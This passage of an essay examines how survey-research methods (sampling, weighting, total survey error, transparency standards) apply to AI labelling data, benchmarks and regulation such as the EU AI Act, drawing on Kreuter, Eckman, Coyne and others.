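Kreuter helped create the Facebook-based survey. She co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced it, and her university in Maryland ran the international version. She also co-wrote *The US COVID-19 Trends and Impact Survey* (Salomon, Reinhart and colleagues, 2021), which presents the US results. In it, she and her co-authors concede that survey biases persist at any sample size and that smaller, more careful surveys would probably be more accurate. They defend the survey as a way to follow trends and compare places, arguing that its biases were unlikely to change quickly.

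Reinhart and Tibshirani, two of the researchers who ran the US survey, replied to an early version of the criticism in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination but argue that it did what they had designed it to do. By early May its ranking of the states agreed well with the official one, and a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states equally well that summer. They add that selection may not explain the whole error. Some people may have falsely claimed to be vaccinated, and the Axios-Ipsos question, which asked whether respondents knew anyone who had received the vaccine, may have made it easier to admit being unvaccinated.

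Their defence of trends is weaker. In 2020 Kreuter and her co-authors had advised analysts to focus on change over time, because errors that stay constant over short periods cancel out. Reinhart and Tibshirani's own model shows how this can fail. In it, half of the population is half as likely as the rest to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to respond. The survey's estimate is then always 1.2 times the true rate, so it is 18 per cent when the true rate is 15 and 72 per cent when the true rate is 60. The error grows from 3 points to 12 even though nobody's willingness to respond has changed, so the survey exaggerates the rise. Such a survey can show when and where vaccination is increasing, but not by how much.

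### Adaptive alignment

Even a perfectly weighted pool represents people's views only at the time of labelling. Kreuter took up this problem in *Adaptive Alignment*, an invited talk at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. Alignment means making AI systems act according to human values and social norms, and Kreuter asked what they should align to. Because norms differ between groups and change over time, she called for methods that can adapt, and for lasting cooperation between social scientists and AI researchers to keep systems up to date.

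Kreuter proposes drawing this data from survey archives. Social scientists have asked samples of many populations the same questions for decades, so the archives record how opinions differ and how they have changed. IKMZ's *Adaptive AI Alignment* (2025), the University of Zurich's announcement of a later talk by Kreuter, describes such data as benchmarks for both training and evaluating AI systems. In her AAPOR address, Kreuter suggested turning the variables held by the ICPSR, a social science data archive at the University of Michigan, into structured training data. She said the archive holds about 7 million variables from more than 21,000 studies.

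She also pointed to Folktables as a precedent. This widely used benchmark is built on the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large annual survey of US households. Its tasks include predicting from a person's other answers whether they have a job or earn more than $50,000. Folktables shows that survey data can become a standard test for AI, but it tests predictions about people's circumstances. A benchmark for values would need a different test, such as comparing a model's answers to an opinion question with those of each age group, country and decade.

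If developers use one archive for both purposes, a model that has seen the survey results in training could repeat them in the test. Developers would have to hold some surveys back or test with new ones. New surveys are also the only way to notice that a norm has changed. Kreuter warned in the address that artificial respondents cannot replace new surveys. AI can generate as many respondents as researchers like, which would eliminate nonresponse, but she said it has not solved nonresponse bias. A model that has learned from the people who answer has little basis for guessing how the others differ.

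### Which people, and for what purpose

All these methods need a target population, and Eckman and colleagues say in a footnote to the 2024 paper that they have not defined one. It could be the people who use a model or the people whom it affects. Statistical methods can adjust the data to match any chosen population, but they can't determine which one to choose. The choice changes the result. In the example with two groups, equal shares gave 20 per cent. If group B made up three-quarters of a system's users, weighting to the users would give 15 per cent, while weighting to the people who suffer most of the abuse would give close to 30 per cent.

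Some of Kreuter's colleagues in statistics at LMU doubt that developers should try to match models to people's observed views at all. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, also start from total survey error. They list many of the same biases but conclude that developers should avoid training models on observed human behaviour before release, because the biases then become hard to separate from everything else the model learned. They prefer explicit principles, and corrections after release.

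They argue that people break rules they agree with. Most people accept that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, but in experiments they often break this rule, especially when there are many options. A model that copies their choices will copy these mistakes too. AI systems can also change the opinions that developers are trying to measure. In PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings, the preferences people showed in conversation differed from those they had stated in a survey beforehand. This matters for survey archives, which hold only stated preferences.

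Rodemann and colleagues' own experiment is less persuasive. They compared two ways of generating text with GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. One method scored better on similarity to human writing, and the other on fixed criteria for coherence and variety. Human evaluators preferred the second method's text for coherence in 57 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. The result suggests that imitating human writing is a poor way to produce text people prefer. But the researchers still relied on people's observed judgments to decide which method was better, and the evaluators who make such judgments need to be representative just as much as the people who label data.

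Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, offers a way to decide when representation matters. The philosopher Steve Coyne argues that labellers can extend the developer's own judgment, supply evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Each role calls for different people:

| Question | Labellers' role | Suitable labellers |
|---|---|---|
| Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extend the developer's judgment | People who judge as the developer would |
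| Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge |
| Is it offensive to repeat a rude word from a song? | Evidence about community standards | A representative group |
| Should a chatbot take a position on a disputed election? | Authority | A randomly chosen, representative group |

Kreuter's case is strong for the last two questions but weak for the first two. Weighting judgments about a dose to match the population would only reduce the influence of the pharmacists' answers. Proportional weights can also be wrong when labellers look for harm. Coyne notes that sometimes only people in a particular situation can foresee how a decision will hurt them, so a developer needs a wide range of labellers, including members of groups too small to get much weight.

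A developer who is unclear about the labellers' role may also create selection bias. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they generally turned away applicants who agreed with them on less than 75 per cent of test labels. Coyne finds this consistent with using labellers to extend the developer's judgment. In a project meant to capture community standards, the same test would create selection bias by removing people because of the labels they give. The test items that survey researchers recommend for catching careless labellers carry this risk whenever the "known answer" is the developer's opinion.

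Coyne argues that labellers can speak for the public only if the developer chose them at random or as a representative group and agreed to accept their decisions. Weights can correct an estimate from volunteers, but they probably cannot give the volunteers the authority to speak for the public. Explicit principles, which Rodemann and colleagues favour, raise the same issue because somebody has to choose them. Coyne describes a version of constitutional AI in which a representative outside group writes the principles and a model applies them. The developer would then have to recruit that group as carefully as good survey researchers recruit respondents.

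## Documenting the data and deciding who checks them

A developer who recruited labellers carefully and one who took whoever signed up may produce files that look the same. Outsiders can tell the files apart only if they know the data's provenance, the record of where the data came from and what people did to them afterwards. Kreuter told LMU in January 2025 that people who use digital data often pay no attention to how the data arose. Her examples include the step counter in a handbag and a device that several people share. She thinks platform operators are partly responsible, because they are reluctant to reveal how their algorithms work.

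### What developers should release

Eckman and colleagues ask developers to publish how they collected their labels whenever they release a dataset or a model. They list the details to include, each of which helps an outsider look for a different kind of error.

| What to release | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Labelling instructions | Whether the definition fits the concept, for example whether "toxic" includes veiled threats |
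| Examples in the instructions | Whether they are all obvious cases |
| Test questions | Whether the "known answers" are facts or the developer's opinions |
| Wording of the prompts | Whether the wording pushed labellers towards one answer |
| Information about the labellers | Which groups are missing, and whether weighting could restore the balance |
| Whether social scientists or subject experts took part | Whether anyone trained in data collection reviewed the task, and whether experts judged questions of fact |

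These documents show where errors may be but not how large they are. To measure an error, somebody has to give a sample of the same items to new labellers and compare the labels, which requires the original instructions and wording. Eckman and colleagues suspect that poor documentation is one reason researchers have struggled to replicate benchmark datasets. Their list does not mention the individual labels. If a developer publishes only the majority's choice for each item, nobody else can reweight the labellers or study where they disagreed, so there is a good case for adding the separate labels, with a code number in place of each labeller's name.

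The model for this proposal is AAPOR's Transparency Initiative, which began in 2014. Member firms agree to disclose the wording and order of their questions and answer options, how they recruited respondents and how they weighted the results. AAPOR does not judge the quality of the methods, so a member may use a poor sample as long as it describes the sample openly.

### Whether disclosure makes data more accurate

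In support of the initiative, Eckman and colleagues cite the polling analyst Nate Silver, who found in 2023 that its members outperformed other pollsters. They conclude that a firm's willingness to disclose its methods is a proxy for the quality of its estimates. This does not imply that disclosure made the polls better, since good firms may be more willing to join.

An invented example illustrates the gap this could create. Ten careful polling firms miss election results by 4 points on average, and ten careless ones miss by 6. Eight of the careful firms join the initiative, but only two of the careless ones do. The members' average error is 4.4 points and the other firms' is 5.6, although joining changed nobody's methods. A better test would compare how much members' errors changed after they joined with how much other firms' errors changed over the same elections.

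If disclosure is a sign of quality because good firms volunteer for it, a law that forced every firm to disclose would destroy the signal. In the example, all 20 firms would be members, so membership would reveal nothing. Disclosure would then help only by letting outsiders find mistakes. Critics of the Facebook-based vaccination survey, for example, could see from its published methods that the weights left out education and race. But they also had an official count of vaccinations that showed the survey was wrong. Pollsters get a similar check at every election, while a developer who collects opinions about toxic posts usually gets none.

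### What developers disclose

AI researchers had already proposed similar documents. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues suggested that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components, describing how its makers collected and processed the data. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues followed in 2019 with model cards, which describe a model's intended uses and how well it works for different groups. In *Data quality and artificial intelligence* (2019), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) found no agreed standard for describing datasets in AI. It recommended learning from social science archives, which have long recorded the population, sampling method and dates of each study in a common format.

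Most leading developers still disclose little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic scorecard, gave AI companies an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The 2025 edition used new criteria and covered new companies, so disclosure may have fallen less than the scores did. Training data were among the subjects on which companies were most secretive. IBM scored 95, which suggests that companies can disclose much more than most do. The five papers that Eckman and colleagues praise for openness about labelling, including OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, all date from 2020 to 2022.

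Companies have reasons to keep their labelling instructions secret, because the instructions describe in detail how a company wants its model to behave and a competitor could copy them. Survey researchers now face the same conflict between secrecy and disclosure. In *Successfully Navigating the Disruption AI will Bring to Survey Research*, Rothschild, Buskirk, Kreuter and colleagues (2025) report that several presenters at AAPOR's 2025 conference treated the way they instruct AI models as proprietary. Kreuter and her co-authors want journals and professional associations to require disclosure of AI use, commercial ties and funding. An AI developer could also show its labelling instructions to an auditor in confidence, although the public would then have to trust the auditor.

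Publishing details about labellers can compromise their privacy. About 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT. A table that divided 40 people by sex, five countries and four age groups would have 40 cells, with an average of one person in each, so a reader who knew a labeller might be able to pick out that person's answers. Publishing separate totals for sex, country and age would reduce the risk, but readers couldn't tell, for example, whether all the older labellers were men.

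Researchers could instead study the full records inside a secure system. Kreuter told LMU that Germans tend to protect data instead of people, and that safe use is possible. In a project with Bavarian authorities, she and her colleagues moved 60,000 folders of official records into a secure cloud, where students and doctoral candidates could use them for research. A developer could offer similar access to labels, though it would have to let in researchers who might criticise it.

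The extra work is a weaker objection. A developer has already written the instructions, examples and prompts, so publishing them takes little effort. Recording labellers' traits takes more, and the developer has to do it during collection because it may be impossible to trace the labellers later.

### European rules on data

Some evidence suggests that poor documentation causes problems for developers themselves. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who worked on machine learning products. Missing documentation was a problem for 41 per cent of them, second only to missing values, at 43 per cent. Wang and colleagues give a range of 34 to 48 per cent for the documentation figure, but this accounts only for random sampling error. They recruited people through their own contacts and online communities,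 and acknowledge that this could bias the results.

In the same survey, 68 per cent said they dealt with data problems because the problems could affect their model's performance. This motive is weak when a flaw does not lower the test score, as in the job-advert example, which is an argument for legal requirements.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains such requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and policing. Article 10 requires developers to manage the collection, origin, labelling and cleaning of their data, and to state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". Measurement and representation are the two sides of total survey error. The datasets must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors, but the article sets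 no figure for any of these. Developers must also keep technical documentation, including datasheets and labelling procedures, for regulators but not for the public.

The Act set August 2026 as the start date for Article 10. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Wang and colleagues, writing while the proposal was pending, say the article was already shaping discussions of data quality. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, developers assess their own compliance. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template covers sources such as websites and licensed datasets, but not labellers.

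Five years before the Act, FRA had urged policymakers to adopt the survey distinction between measurement and representation. A lender that uses income to assess creditworthiness, for instance, has to ask whether the income figures are accurate and whether income is a good indicator. FRA notes that European privacy law already requires accurate personal data, but that people usually take this to mean each person's record is correct. A dataset can meet that standard and still leave out most of the people a system will affect. FRA therefore suggests asking where the data came from, whether they suit the algorithm's purpose, who is under-represented, what is missing, and which period and places the data cover.

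FRA also describes a court-ordered warning about representation. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that his sentencing judge had referred to a computer-generated estimate of his risk of reoffending. In 2016 the state's Supreme Court found no violation of his rights, but it ruled that reports to judges must disclose that the software compares defendants with a national sample, not with the population of Wisconsin. The warning gives judges a reason to be cautious, but they can't use it to determine whether a particular score is too high or too low.

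### What data-quality scores can detect

Regulators who want something more definite than "sufficiently representative" may turn to numerical scores. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards body, defines 18 such scores. ETSI tried eight of them on Adult, a dataset of 32,561 records from a 1994 US census database. Many developers use Adult to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Four of the results show what such scores can miss.

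| Score | How ETSI calculated it | Result | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Share of table cells that contain a value | 99.1% | People who have no record at all |
| Coverage | Number of racial categories present, out of five | 100% | Groups that are present but too small |
| Label quality | Share of people with capital gains above $50,000 whose label is "high income" | 100% | Errors in the labels of everyone else |
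| Representation bias | Women's rate of high income divided by men's | 0.36 | Groups with too few records |

The coverage calculation would count a racial category as present even if it had only one record. It did not include sex, although women make up only 33 per cent of the records. The perfect score for label quality is based on 153 people whose capital gains alone put them above the income threshold. ETSI did not check the other 32,408 labels against any outside source.

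The score for representation bias compares how often two groups have a favourable outcome, here a high income, rather than how well the dataset matches the population, which is what representation means in surveys. ETSI notes that people often treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of bias. In the dataset, 10.9 per cent of women and 30.6 per cent of men have high incomes, which gives a ratio of 0.36. Deleting half of the women at random would leave the ratio about the same, so the score cannot show who is missing from the data. A perfect sample of a country where women earn much less than men would fall below the 0.8 threshold, while a dataset with 10,000 men and 100 women would pass if both groups had the same share of high earners. The score may still reveal an inequality that a model could learn.

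The dataset includes a survey weight for each record, which a statistician would use to compare the records with the population. ETSI lists the weights among the sensitive items that should be encrypted or masked, because somebody might use them to trace people. This privacy advice could therefore make representation errors harder to find.

ETSI's scores are better at finding processing errors, such as blank cells, duplicate records and contradictory entries. They can also show whether a developer has documented where the data came from. The scores need true values for comparison to detect measurement errors, and ETSI concedes that public data about people rarely include them. Its label-quality formula compares labels with experts' answers, so it works better for identifying lorries in pictures than for judging whether posts are offensive. None of the scores can show whether a click was the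 right thing to measure. ETSI concludes that assessing data quality is not a mechanical process, but it also recommends a formal specification with automated tests and expects data owners to check and report on their own data. A developer could then publish a coverage score of 100 per cent for a very unbalanced dataset.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

Buyers and regulators also judge AI systems by benchmarks, which can have the same problems. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a review by 29 experts of the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks, meaning whether each test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Many had vague or disputed definitions of what they tested, and only about 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare models. Without such methods, a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects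 a better model or a lucky choice of questions.

The review gives the example of mathematics exams taken without a calculator. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from these exams may not show how well a model performs when the arithmetic is harder. Survey researchers would recognise this as a sampling problem, because the questions do not represent the range of problems the score is supposed to cover. The review supports Kreuter's claim that her profession's methods apply to benchmarks. It also shows that AI researchers can apply such methods themselves, often with help from other fields.

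### Statisticians as guardians of data quality

The case for involving social scientists is older than Kreuter's work on AI. In 2019 Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They reasoned that developers who want AI to do what people want have to study people, including their biases and errors of judgment. They proposed experiments in which people play the part of future AI systems. For example, two people might debate a question to test whether a third, acting as judge, can pick the honest side. Irving and Askell mainly wanted social scientists to help design and test training methods.

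Kreuter went further in her 2025 presidential address to AAPOR, calling on survey researchers to help set standards for how AI represents people's attitudes. She asked whether the association could become a strategic partner of Meta, Anthropic, Amazon and OpenAI. In her plan, AAPOR would supply data and act as "a guardian of data quality". She suggested that AI companies might help pay for high-quality surveys, which researchers could also use to correct cheaper data from volunteers.

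Some of this cooperation has begun. Kreuter announced that a conference on language models had accepted a proposal for a workshop designed by Eckman and others. The workshop, Natural Language in Public Opinion Research (NLPOR), was intended to bring survey and language researchers together in October 2025. The two groups could learn from each other. Eckman and colleagues observe that survey researchers concentrate on finding and explaining errors, while AI researchers prefer solutions that they can distribute as software. Finding and explaining errors is useful for inspecting data, but developers with deadlines also need ways to fix them.

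AAPOR has made more progress with standards for its own members. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, the report of an AAPOR task force, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) set out what survey researchers should disclose when they use AI. At a minimum, they should disclose which tasks the AI performed, how many human respondents took part, and how people checked the results. The report is written for people who create surveys, not for vendors of AI tools, so it deals with AI in surveys. In her address, Kreuter also calls for survey standards in AI, which would require the cooperation of AI companies or a law.

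A partner that depends on AI companies' money may not be an independent check on them. AAPOR would have to criticise the data practices of firms that paid for its members' surveys and perhaps bought their data. Auditors faced a similar conflict, and after the Enron scandal the United States barred them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. AI companies could instead pay into a fund that somebody else distributes, with a guarantee that researchers may publish whatever they find. The Facebook-based vaccination survey suggests that outside access matters too, because researchers outside the partnership between Facebook and the universities exposed the survey's misleading margins of error.

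Survey researchers also stand to gain from their own advice, because rules requiring representative samples and expert review would create work for them. Kreuter told her audience that some colleagues had lost their jobs, and invited listeners to think about "a business pivot". Anyone can check the evidence on selection bias, so this interest doesn't make the recommendations wrong, but it is a reason to ask for proof that each requirement improves AI systems enough to justify its cost. There is still little such proof for current models.

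National statistical offices might be better placed to check data because they do not depend on contracts from AI companies. FRA cites the code of practice for European official statistics, which calls for regular assessment of sources and results, with outside experts where appropriate. But few of these offices have experience with AI training data, and they would need access to records that companies now keep secret.

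Good data do not show that a system is safe in use, whoever checks them. FRA similarly says that how an algorithm works and how well it predicts matter as much as its data. A chatbot trained on careful labels from a representative group could still help a user who disguises a harmful request. Statisticians could estimate how often such failures happen by having people judge a random sample of real conversations. But if a dangerous failure occurred once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would have only a 1 per cent chance of containing one. Finding failures that rare requires people who deliberately try to cause them.
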